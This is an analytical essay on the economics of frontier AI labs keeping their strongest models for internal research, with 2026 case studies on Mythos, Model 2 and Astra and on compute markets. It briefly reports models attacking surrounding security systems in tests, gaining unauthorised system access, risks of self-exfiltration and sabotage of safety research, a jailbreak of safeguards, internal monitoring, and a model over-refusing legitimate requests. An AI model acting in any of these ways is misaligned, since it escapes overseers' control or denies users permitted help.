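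A 20% chance that the explosion comes early is also large enough to matter. If winning were worth $10 trillion to a lab, raising its chance of winning in that case by one percentage point would be worth 20% of $100 billion, or $20 billion, before discounting.

### What a lab could afford to give up

By a rough estimate from Anthropic's accounts, the company would lose more in sales by displacing customers than it would spend renting extra compute. At third-quarter rates, it was earning $68 billion a year and spending $40 billion on compute. If customers used 40% of that compute and researchers used the rest, giving researchers 10% more would take 6% of the total. Customers would lose 15% of their compute, which at unchanged prices would reduce Anthropic's sales by about $10.2 billion a year. Renting the same amount of compute at the company's average rate would cost $2.4 billion a year.

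If progress rises in line with research output, the earlier example with equal weights gives an estimate of the benefit. The table shows the extra progress as the number of days the lab would have needed to make it without AI.

| Situation | Extra progress per year from 10% more research compute | Lost sales per day gained | Rent per day gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 18 days | $570 million | $130 million |
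| Ten times the thinking, elasticity 0.5 | 60 days | $170 million | $40 million |
| Ten times the thinking, elasticity 2 | 37 days | $280 million | $65 million |

AI therefore makes extra compute a much better buy for research, especially when compute is the bottleneck. Whether that justifies displacing customers depends on how much revenue the progress adds. If a 60-day gain raised Anthropic's revenue by 10%, or $6.8 billion a year, the extra revenue would cover the rent on the compute in about four months and the lost sales in 18 months. If it raised revenue by 50%, it would cover the lost sales in under four months.

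Under the more modest assumption, a lab gains from renting chips for research, but it gains from turning customers away only if there are no chips to rent. Faster research could make turning customers away worthwhile even when chips are available, but only if the lab keeps its lead long enough to earn the money back.

### Followers who skip the research bill

Competitors can shorten that time by using the models the leader sells. Parker Whitfill, co-author of the 2025 study, gives the example of a lab that uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. If the lab then releases GPT-8, a rival can use it to build GPT-9 without having paid for the research behind GPT-7 or GPT-8. The rival could even end up ahead, having spent far less.

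Nathan Lambert is also sceptical of a lasting lead, writing in Interconnects in early 2026 that claims of RSI giving closed labs "an unassailable advantage are overblown". Lambert expected both open and closed models to improve rapidly, and thought new products such as background agents could run on either. The remark was brief and came before METR's findings, and Lambert didn't discuss what would happen if the leading lab doubled its speed and its followers didn't.

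The leader can respond to Whitfill's argument by keeping GPT-8 for its own researchers. It could sell a weaker general model, a strong but narrow one, or only the products that GPT-8 helped to make. It could also limit how much of GPT-8 each customer can use, which would hinder a rival that needed thousands of copies working at once. None of these measures would help if someone stole the model's parameters.

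How much the leader loses by releasing the model also depends on σ. A follower with the same model but a tenth of the leader's compute, roughly the gap Epoch AI describes for many Chinese and open-weight developers, could buy the same tenfold increase in thinking. It would then produce 11% as much research as the leader if σ is 0.5, and 70% as much if σ is 2.

A lab whose research is short of compute has a strong reason to keep its chips, but it can sell its best model without helping rivals much. If thinking can replace most experiments, the lab has less need for the extra chips, but selling the model would help rivals more.

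## Why the strongest models are held back

A lab may keep its best model to itself to protect a research lead, as in Whitfill's example, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI mostly cited danger as their reason. A lab that is waiting for better safeguards will probably sell the model eventually, while one that values its research above its sales may never sell it.

### The record of 2026

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February. According to its *System Card* (2026), the company had first spent 24 hours checking that the model was unlikely to damage internal systems, a step it had never taken before. After a data leak revealed the model, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that a few customers were also trying it by 26 March.

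On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not put its Mythos model on general sale, because the model could find unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them. More than 40 organisations got access to help them secure their own code and open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. Eleven of them, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, joined Project Glasswing, a defensive programme. The terms restricted them to cybersecurity work.

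Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public, but it soon released a successor. In late May, Anthropic said that progress on safeguards would let it release models of similar ability within weeks, as Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported. On 9 June it released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has filters that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted partners get Claude Mythos 5, without the relevant filters. By then, Anthropic's staff had been using a model of this class for 105 days.

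Three days later, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. According to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), the government first let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 was back worldwide by 1 July, 19 days after the order.

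In August, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model called Model 2 in a risk report covering the period up to 15 July. Staff used it "heavily" for coding, agent work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to sell. Given the report's cutoff date, Anthropic had Model 2 for at least a month before the public heard of it.

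OpenAI's Astra had a shorter public delay. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety policy. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human help. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later, according to Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026), it launched the model for a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and API customers to follow within days. Only a small group of testers got its most advanced hacking abilities at first.

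| Model | Internal use | First outside access | General sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | From 24 February | By 26 March | Never, but Fable 5 followed on 9 June |
| Model 2 | By mid-July | None announced | None planned |
| GPT-6 Astra | Before 7 August | 3 September | Within days of 3 September |

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions at both labs. They said that by November, many employees no longer believed the newest internal models could be released safely. Some proposed that the labs stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. Others wanted the labs to stop training new models altogether.

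Mills's sources were anonymous, and the article doesn't say how many employees held each view. But two dozen sources are too many for the debate to be the invention of a few unhappy staff. The labs were also getting a lot of use out of unreleased models by then, since an Anthropic mathematician had just used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

### Four motives that can look alike

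A lab might hold a model back because the model is dangerous, the government wants to examine it, competitors might distil it, or the lab gains more from using it privately. These motives can all cause the same delay, but they would lead the lab to behave differently in other ways.

| Motive | Likely behaviour | When access should widen |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of misuse or loss of control | The lab restricts risky uses inside the company as well as outside | When the safeguards pass their tests |
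| Government vetting | The lab waits for officials even if it thinks the model is ready | When officials agree |
| Protection from distillation | The lab limits bulk access but lets trusted customers in | When filters work or rivals have caught up |
| Commercial or research advantage | The lab uses the model heavily and keeps rivals away from it | When rivals have something as good, or sales become worth more |

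Heavy internal use of a model is weak evidence of why a lab isn't selling it, because the lab will want to use a useful model whatever its reason for withholding it. Public explanations are not much better evidence, because it sounds nobler for a lab to say a model is too dangerous to sell than to say it is too valuable.

Actions that go against a lab's own interests are more informative. A lab that limits its own researchers' access to a model probably does believe the model is dangerous. The clearest evidence of a private advantage would be a lab heavily using a model it refused to sell, even though the model had passed its safety tests and officials had no objection to it.

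### Applying the tests

The danger posed by Mythos Preview explains most of how Anthropic handled it. The company let outside partners use the model for cyber defence, and sold a model of the same class only once that model had filters. Several of the partners, including Google and Microsoft, develop competing models, and a lab worried mainly about competitors would be unlikely to choose them. However, the terms limited partners to cybersecurity work, so they couldn't use Mythos Preview to build their own AI.

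The system card notes that Anthropic's safety policy did not require the company to withhold the model. Anthropic therefore gave up sales that its own rules allowed, though perhaps fewer than it seems. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that the company had never formally planned to put this version on general sale.

A shortage of chips may have contributed. The Decoder reported that, at launch, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions only until 22 June, then charge subscribers for usage until it had enough capacity to restore the model to their plans. If Anthropic lacked the chips to keep Fable 5 in subscriptions in June, it may also have lacked them for Mythos Preview in April. That would be a commercial reason to hold a model back, unrelated to keeping it for research.

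Whatever the motive, Anthropic's researchers got a head start, because they could use Mythos Preview for any kind of work while partners could use it only for security.

The government clearly caused the June suspension, since Anthropic objected to it. After seeing a demonstration of the jailbreak, the company said it exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The order applied to foreign nationals, so Anthropic's American employees could keep using models that no customer could buy. A government ban can therefore increase a lab's private lead even when the lab opposes the ban.

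Distillation doesn't seem to explain any of the delays. Fable 5 went on sale with a filter against distillation, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI offered Astra through its API within days of launch, although an API gives competitors the automated access they need to collect answers in bulk.

Model 2 is the model most likely to give Anthropic a research advantage. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. On the company's index of general ability, it was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of normal progress. Such a model is worth much more to Anthropic than to most customers.

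But this does not show that Anthropic was hoarding the model. Preparing a model for sale takes safety tests, new filters and engineering work, which may not be worthwhile for a month's progress. The same risk report describes another unreleased model, Model 1, which is similar in ability to Mythos 5 and which Anthropic didn't expect to use widely even internally. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic might consider Model 2 too dangerous to release, or worry that releasing it would speed up other labs.

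If Model 2 was a month ahead in July, customers probably had a model with better general ability, Claude Fable 5.2, by November. It is harder to tell whether Fable 5.2 is also better at research.

The evidence that danger was the reason for holding a model back is stronger for Astra, because OpenAI restricted its own work too. OpenAI says Astra refuses 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task, Sol tried in 56% of cases and Astra never did. Both results compare Astra with an older model, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the weeks of delay.

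Officials do not appear to have caused that delay. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House of its plans while the government was still working out how to review new models, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The proposal that staff debated in November would be the hardest case to judge. A lab could adopt internal-only use because it sincerely considered a model too dangerous to sell, or because it wanted to keep the model for research. Mills reports that some people would still let customers buy products made with the model, as Kantrowitz recommended on commercial grounds. To tell which motive was at work, outsiders would have to look at how strictly the lab controlled the model internally.

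### Danger also limits use inside the lab

OpenAI's treatment of Astra shows that a lab can withhold a model without making full use of it. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold while it moved them to more secure systems, giving priority to safety work. It had also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it didn't restart its largest planned run until 28 August. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI deactivated another unreleased model, so neither customers nor researchers could use it.

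Precautions also use chips. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute being monitored. If its researchers' agents used 100 megawatts, monitoring them would take another 20, which would cost $250 million a year at $12.5 million per megawatt. A more dangerous model needs more supervision, which reduces the profit from keeping it for research.

Anthropic was less restrictive, giving staff wide access to Mythos Preview after its 24-hour review in February. In August, days before OpenAI described its pauses, Anthropic said its safeguards were good enough that it did not need to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. The two labs were worried about similar hacking abilities but made different choices, so danger doesn't determine how much a lab will use a model.

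An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills in November, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A lab's own agents work close to the systems that train and store its models. Mowshowitz lists the risks Anthropic considers, including a model undermining safety research, corrupting later models' training data, or copying itself out of the company. Several labs reported in 2026 that models had gained unauthorised access to computer systems during internal testing.

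Using a model only internally would prevent customers from misusing it, but would not remove these other dangers. It could increase them if the lab gave its staff a version with fewer restrictions than the one it would sell.

### The pressure to release

A lab that holds back a model loses sales, but perhaps fewer than the model's price suggests. Ramp found that Fable 5 accounted for 11.4% of business spending on Anthropic's models in its first month. Anthropic's revenue averaged $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter, so at that share, a month without Fable 5 would have put about $650 million at risk. Many customers would have used Opus instead, so the loss would have been smaller. The loss grows as more customers depend on the best model.

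Customers can also push a lab to loosen restrictions on a model that is already on sale. Fable 5's customers complained that it refused too many legitimate requests. In early September, shortly before filing to go public, Anthropic released an update that it said would interfere with 85% fewer medical and biology questions. Some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*.

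A stock market listing can encourage caution too. Bove points out that investors would worry if the government could switch off Anthropic's models whenever it liked. After the June suspension, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release. The testing may delay each launch a little, but Anthropic can explain a predictable delay to shareholders more easily than a sudden ban.

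Rivals probably put more pressure on the labs than investors do. In April, Graham expected other companies to release models with capabilities like Mythos Preview's in six to 18 months. Astra went on sale less than five months later, at the same price per token as Fable 5. If a lab waits much longer than its safeguards require, customers may already be able to buy something similar elsewhere. Anthropic made a related argument in February, when it weakened its commitment to pause training dangerous models. It wrote in its revised policy that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued.

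Employees, however, may push a lab to hold a model back. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it had not paused. If a lab loses researchers because it released a model too soon, it may fall behind anyway.

Sam Altman has said he wants to put the best models in everyone's hands, and gave a reason beyond sales. "Concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing," he told an interviewer in July, Big Technology reported. OpenAI's release of Astra is better evidence of its intentions than the interview. But OpenAI could still delay releases for a long time, or leave some of a model's abilities out of the public version, without contradicting Altman's statement.

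### Lambert's forecast of slower releases

Nathan Lambert expects commercial pressure to push labs towards releasing models later, at least to developers who buy through the API. Besides distillation, the reasons he gives in Interconnects are that labs have a limited supply of tokens to protect and will want to use them where margins are highest. He expects the effects to be clear over five to ten years.

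The releases of 2026 support only part of this forecast. Fable 5 was available through the API on its first day, so developers did not have to wait longer than other customers. Anthropic instead planned to remove the model from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks. That would protect its supply of tokens, as Lambert predicted, but by restricting customers who pay a flat fee. Heavy use by these subscribers raises the lab's costs but not its revenue, whereas API customers pay for each request.

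This suggests that a lab short of chips will favour whoever pays most per token. The lab would then delay developers' access, as Lambert expects, only if it could earn more by using the same tokens in its own products. Distillation could still make labs less willing to offer models through the API, particularly if filters fail, but neither lab has yet kept a flagship model out of its API for long because of it.

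### Limits on the lab's own research

Jeremy Howard objected to Anthropic's June release over who may use the best model for research. Fable 5 had a safeguard that deliberately weakened its help with frontier AI development. After protests, Anthropic changed the safeguard on 11 June so that it passes such requests to an Opus model. According to the system card, Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers whose models might pose similar risks without comparable safeguards.

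In a thread that Willison (2026) reproduced, Howard proposed the opposite rule for anyone who wants to slow recursive self-improvement. Under this rule, the lab with the top model would agree not to use it for frontier research, and everyone else would have access. Howard argued that the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition", and no lab would gain a dangerous amount of power. Howard doesn't want to slow self-improvement, and made the proposal to show that Anthropic's policy contradicted its stated concern.

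The rule might slow progress at the frontier, but it would not stop it. A lab in second place could use the top model to build a better one. It would then become the leader and have to stop its research, while the old leader resumed its own with the new model. The leader would also have to pay for research that mainly helps its competitors.

Howard's charge of inconsistency is harder to answer. If AI-assisted research is dangerous because it moves too fast, Anthropic's own research adds to the danger. The policy makes sense only if Anthropic's safeguards are better than those of the labs it restricts, and outsiders have to take much of that on trust. The policy also gives Anthropic a commercial advantage, so even a sincere safety motive would be hard to tell from self-interest.

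Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since proposed limiting how labs use their own new models. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he set out principles for a law, including one that would make a lab wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research and development. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

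Such a rule would have reduced Anthropic's head start with Mythos Preview, for example if the wait had begun on 24 February, when staff received the early version.

| Length of the wait | Research use could begin | Days of research use before Fable 5 went on sale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 February | 105 |
| 14 days | 10 March | 91 |
| 60 days | 25 April | 45 |
| 90 days | 25 May | 15 |

If labs had to wait 60 days before using a new model for research, the partners who got Mythos Preview on 7 April would have had it for 18 days before Anthropic could use it to build a successor. The wait would not restrict sales, so it would reduce the benefit of keeping a model private. But if the rule applied only to the lab that trained the model, a rival could buy access and use the model for research first.

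The proposed waiting period would slow progress by much less than Amodei has said is desirable. He has argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in an existing model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays were this short because researchers could keep working with the previous AI system, which was only slightly worse. The exact figures depend on the assumptions behind the simulation, but the same reasoning applies whenever new AI systems arrive often.

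Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, which suggests investors were untroubled. But one morning's trading is a poor measure of what they think, and they lose very little from a two-week wait.

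## How internal use would change the market

If OpenAI and Anthropic kept more of the frontier for themselves, their customers would have to use older models or find other suppliers. The change would also affect companies that buy from neither lab, because the two labs rent so many chips that their plans affect what everyone pays for compute.

### The labs' share of the world's compute

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dylan Patel estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic would take about 30% of the compute added worldwide in 2026 and 40% to 50% in 2027. If the trend continues, he expects them to take 70% to 80% in 2028. The table starts from the roughly 4 gigawatts the two labs had together at the beginning of 2026 and adds his figures for each year, using 45% for 2027 and 70% for 2028.

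| Year | New compute worldwide | The two labs' share | Their total at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 gigawatts | 30% | 13 gigawatts |
| 2027 | 50 gigawatts | 45% | 36 gigawatts |
| 2028 | 70 gigawatts | 70% | 85 gigawatts |

Patel also discussed a total of 100 gigawatts by the end of 2028. To reach that total from this path, the labs would need about 92% of the new compute added in 2028.

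Even 85 gigawatts would be well under half of the 200 or more that Patel expects the world to have by then. But the labs' chips would be newer than average. If performance per watt triples every two years, which is the low end of what Patel describes, the two labs would have about 55% of the world's computing performance.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the two labs used 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google and Meta owned about a third of it but used much of their share for things like recommending videos or renting to cloud customers. Even the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's total.

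Despite its title, the article largely agrees with Patel that the two labs' share of the world's compute is growing. In one illustration, they start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples. That would give them about 47% by the end of 2028. Patel also counts the chips Amazon uses to serve Claude, which Epoch AI's main figures leave out.

Epoch AI places more emphasis on chip production, which would limit the labs' growth once they ran out of other people's compute to rent. For the labs to keep quadrupling their compute, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from about $1 trillion.

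### What it would cost to outbid everyone else

Patel doesn't think the labs could take 70% of new compute at today's price of $10 million to $15 million per megawatt. Running an open-weight model is already profitable at that price, so other users have no reason to give up their capacity. He thinks the labs would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt.

Rents for AI chips were already rising in 2026. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price had gone up about 30% that year. In October, the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). The ageing H100 rented for $2.74 an hour that month, according to an index of actual rentals, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, 2026, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*).

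High rents conflict with Patel's other forecast, that labs will give customers a shrinking share of their compute. In his most bullish scenario, a lab earns $100 million per megawatt sold and pays $50 million in rent. If it paid that rent on all its compute, it would have to sell half its compute to cover the rent. At $75 million in revenue per megawatt and today's usual rent, it would have to sell only a sixth. Older, cheaper contracts would lower the average rent, but a lab that outbids everyone for chips needs either more paying customers or more money from investors.

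Higher rents should eventually bring more supply, but Patel expects this to take years. Carl Zeiss, which makes mirrors for the machines that print advanced chips, has only recently started planning for 100 machines a year by the end of the decade.

Customers and the labs' researchers may need more compute at the same time. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens is growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand at current prices is growing about tenfold. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's newest chips could have produced about 20 billion output tokens a second for short requests, but only 500 million for the very long ones that agents often send. Epoch AI puts demand between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, so there may already have been a shortage of chips for agents but not for chat.

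If supply and demand started equal and grew at those rates for a year, prices would have to rise 2.9-fold to balance them at an elasticity of 1, or 1.7-fold at an elasticity of 2. More efficient models would offset part of the rise. The demand estimate is also uncertain because it relies partly on token counts from Google, whose search summaries are short and cheap to produce.

The more compute the labs control, the more their choices affect this balance. If they have 20% of the world's compute and move a tenth of their share from customers to research, the market loses 2% of the world's compute. If they have 55%, the same decision removes 5.5%.

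### Use the chips or rent them out

SpaceX and Meta can build data centres without signing up a customer first, so they can wait to see which use pays best. Suppose SpaceX could earn $20 million a year from a megawatt by running its own models, and Anthropic could earn $50 million from it. Both companies gain from a deal at any rent between those figures. At $30 million, SpaceX makes $10 million more than it would from its own models, and Anthropic keeps $20 million before other costs. Anthropic would have kept $37.5 million at the usual rent of $12.5 million, so the higher rent moves $17.5 million of its profit to SpaceX.

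Anthropic's payments to SpaceX have grown quickly. The May 2026 agreements set a price of $1.25 billion a month, according to SpaceX's listing document, quoted by Willison (2026). *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, probably in December. Parekh reports that SpaceX's AI business drove its first profit as a public company. In the same quarter, short-term compute costs helped push Anthropic into an operating loss.

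SpaceX may not keep all of this profit either. Patel expects Nvidia and memory chip makers to raise their prices when they see what their customers are earning. Memory companies have done so quickly, while TSMC, which manufactures most advanced chips, has raised its prices much more slowly. Patel still expects most compute to rent for less than $20 million per megawatt at the end of 2027.

Either side can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice after initial periods that expire in January and March 2027. At the rents Patel describes, $3.1 billion a month pays for roughly 0.9 to 1.5 gigawatts, which could be 20% to 30% of the compute Anthropic will have at the end of 2026. If SpaceX's own models became good enough that it could make better use of the chips itself, Anthropic could lose that capacity on 90 days' notice.

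### If the labs sell the frontier widely

A lab that sells the best public model earns more per megawatt than other users of the same chips, so it can keep outbidding them, and chip rents rise. The best public model stays expensive at launch, especially if agents need more tokens than the chips can produce. Epoch AI expects people who need the frontier to pay more for it, while everyday users move to smaller models that soon match today's frontier.

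Open-weight suppliers would face higher costs because of the labs' success. If rent makes up 60% of what a host charges, doubling the rent raises the price of the cheap model by 60%, even if the host earns nothing extra. Some suppliers are already short of chips. Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscribers for Kimi K3 because it lacked the compute to serve them, according to the investor data firm YipitData. But open-weight developers could distil the newest frontier models.

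Software firms built on the labs' models would get every improvement immediately, but so would their competitors. Patel says such firms have captured very little of the value of AI so far, and the labs can already undercut them. A coding tool that costs $100 a month might use $60 worth of tokens. At Anthropic's estimated third-quarter return on serving customers, those tokens cost the lab about $14 to produce. If the lab sold the same tool for $75, it would have about $61 left for support and marketing, while a software firm matching that price would have $15.

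Ordinary buyers do best in this outcome if they can use last year's AI capabilities at lower prices, but a chip shortage could delay the price cuts.

### If the labs sell an older tier and keep the newest

The best public model would then be something like six months old, and its price would fall as other models caught up with it. In the earlier example of a 100-step task, a better open model lowered the maximum a buyer would pay the lab from $50 to $29 a run. Once the open model is as accurate as the lab's, the lab can't charge a premium for quality.

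The effect on rents could go either way. The lab earns less from each megawatt it sells, so its sales revenue justifies a lower bid for chips. But its researchers have a better model than anyone else, which may make another megawatt of experiments more valuable to them. Rents would stay high if investors were willing to fund that research and soften otherwise.

Open-weight suppliers would win customers from the labs and benefit from any fall in rents, but they would lose the chance to distil the newest models. So they could probably catch up with the public frontier quickly but would find it harder to keep pace with the private one.

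Software firms would have cheaper models and a wider choice of suppliers, but a sudden release could hurt them. A firm might spend a year building around the limits of the public model, only for the lab to release a model without those limits that it had been using internally all along.

Most ordinary buyers would pay less and notice no loss, because the older tier already does their work. But buyers whose work only the newest model can do, such as a laboratory stuck on a hard chemistry problem, couldn't buy the help they need at any price.

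### If the labs sell mainly finished products

A lab might stop selling tokens from its best model and sell only the model's finished work, such as a piece of software or an audit. The model would then have no price of its own, and the lab could charge customers according to what the result was worth instead of how many tokens it took.

If a lab earned more per megawatt from internal use than from selling tokens, it could pay higher rents. But like the lab that took up trading in the earlier example, it may earn less from a business it doesn't know than it gave up in token sales, and then it couldn't bid as much for chips.

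Software firms would lose access to the best model and face a competitor that had it, but their costs would fall. If the maker of the coding tool replaces $60 worth of frontier tokens with $5 worth of tokens from an open model, it can cut its price from $100 to $50 and still have $45 left after paying for tokens, up from $40. It could survive with a somewhat worse product, but probably not if the lab's private model were years ahead.

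Open-weight suppliers and any lab that kept selling tokens would gain the most from this outcome, because every software firm that lost access to a lab's models would need a replacement.

Ordinary buyers might get excellent products in the markets the labs chose to enter, but they would find it harder to compare models or switch between them. People with unusual needs would depend on firms using second-best models. A hospital that wants a tool for one rare disease, for example, is unlikely to be a lab's first priority.

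### Why a lab can't withhold its best model for long

Patel describes how holding back its best models from the public would hurt a lab. If its best public model stopped improving, other models would become competitive with it. The lab's revenue per megawatt would then stall or fall, and it could no longer pay more for chips than everyone else.

A rough example shows how fast this could happen. Suppose a lab sells 40% of its compute and uses the rest for research. It earns $50 million per megawatt sold when its public model is six months ahead of the open ones and $15 million when that model has no lead, with revenue falling evenly as the lead shrinks. Now suppose the lab stops releasing new models.

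| Months since the last release | Remaining lead | Revenue per megawatt sold | Average rent that sales could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | $50 million | $20 million |
| 3 | 3 months | $32.5 million | $13 million |
| 6 | None | $15 million | $6 million |

After three months, the lab's sales barely cover today's usual rent, and after six months they cover less than half of it. A real lab would lose customers more slowly if they had long contracts or software that was hard to move, and more quickly if a rival lab released a better model in the meantime.

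Followers can catch up with less compute than the leader used. Denain and Wu found that most of a lab's research compute goes to exploration, and a follower that can work out which ideas succeeded can skip much of it. But followers have less to learn from if the leader keeps its model and methods secret.

This feedback limits some kinds of withholding much more than others. A lab that releases every model three months late gives up half its lead in the example, but the lead doesn't keep shrinking, because its public models improve as fast as its private ones. It goes on earning about $32.5 million per megawatt, which it could accept if the delay helped its research enough. Only a delay that keeps growing, or a refusal to release anything new, puts a lab in the bottom row of the table.

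The feedback also weakens if all the leading labs hold back, because of a law or shared fears. Customers then can't switch to a better closed model, though they can still switch to an open one. Patel argues that regulation slows the American labs much more than it slows Chinese open-weight developers.

A lab can also ignore falling revenue for a while if investors believe in its research or it already has enough chips under contract. Anthropic has reserved a great deal of compute, but those contracts commit it to very large payments.

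### Bills that don't depend on sales

Anthropic's filing amendment of 10 November listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mostly for compute (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The total in the previous amendment excluded a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026).

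Anthropic could avoid some of these payments. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion was subject to conditions or termination rights. But *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must spend at least $276.2 billion with Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. It can leave each agreement only if that supplier seriously breaches it, although it can cancel capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

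Anthropic's customers have promised much less. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future sales under contract. It has been offering lower prices to businesses that sign fixed multi-year deals.

Suppose Anthropic's revenue stays at its third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year, and its costs other than compute are $20 billion a year. In the first year, it would spend $23 billion more than it took in. From then through 2030, its compute commitments average $117 billion a year, so the annual gap would grow to about $69 billion. The $131.9 billion it had in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, plus the roughly $60 billion it planned to raise by selling shares, would run out in early 2030.

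By the end of 2030, Anthropic would be about $57 billion short. If the commitments include the full SpaceX agreements, cancelling them from July 2027 would save around $71 billion and close the gap. If revenue fell by a quarter and stayed there, the shortfall would be about $129 billion, more than cancelling the SpaceX agreements would save.

Four years of flat revenue would be a drastic change for a company that grew 47% in one quarter. Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic plans its commitments around a low-growth case near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. But its finances have looked healthy for only a short time. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned about 69 cents for each dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025.

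Anthropic's suppliers would share the losses if it couldn't pay. *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (Idaho Business Review, 2026) cites a report that contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI made up more than half of a $2 trillion backlog of orders at the major cloud companies. The chip designer Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of the roughly $35 billion owed by a company that leases Google's chips to Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

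Some suppliers also finance Anthropic, but with conditions. Zinner reports that Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, partly depending on Anthropic's revenue, and can defer that part if Anthropic misses its targets. The money could therefore be unavailable when Anthropic needs it most.

These contracts affect how long Anthropic could withhold its best models. They let it keep many of its chips even if it can no longer outbid other companies for new ones. But from late 2027, it will need about $137 billion a year to cover its commitments and other costs, twice its third-quarter revenue. If demand disappoints, Anthropic, like any lab with fixed contracts, would have more chips for its researchers but less money to pay for them.

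### Could self-improvement drive profits to zero?

Some people expect recursive self-improvement to destroy the labs' profits. Because the labs train on similar data and use similar chips, their AI systems should eventually find methods that work about equally well if they keep redesigning themselves. Customers would then choose by price, and the labs would undercut each other until prices barely covered costs. Competition or regulation often keeps profits low for water companies and farms, even though people can't live without what they supply.

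A lab could still profit from data that no competitor has, or earn back its investment while it is a few months ahead. The forecast is about what happens after such leads disappear.

Leads between labs will disappear only if the methods approach some limit, where the leader runs out of improvements and the followers catch up. Far from that limit, faster research can widen the gap. If two labs are six months apart and both double their pace, the second is still six months behind, but that gap now represents a year of progress at the old pace.

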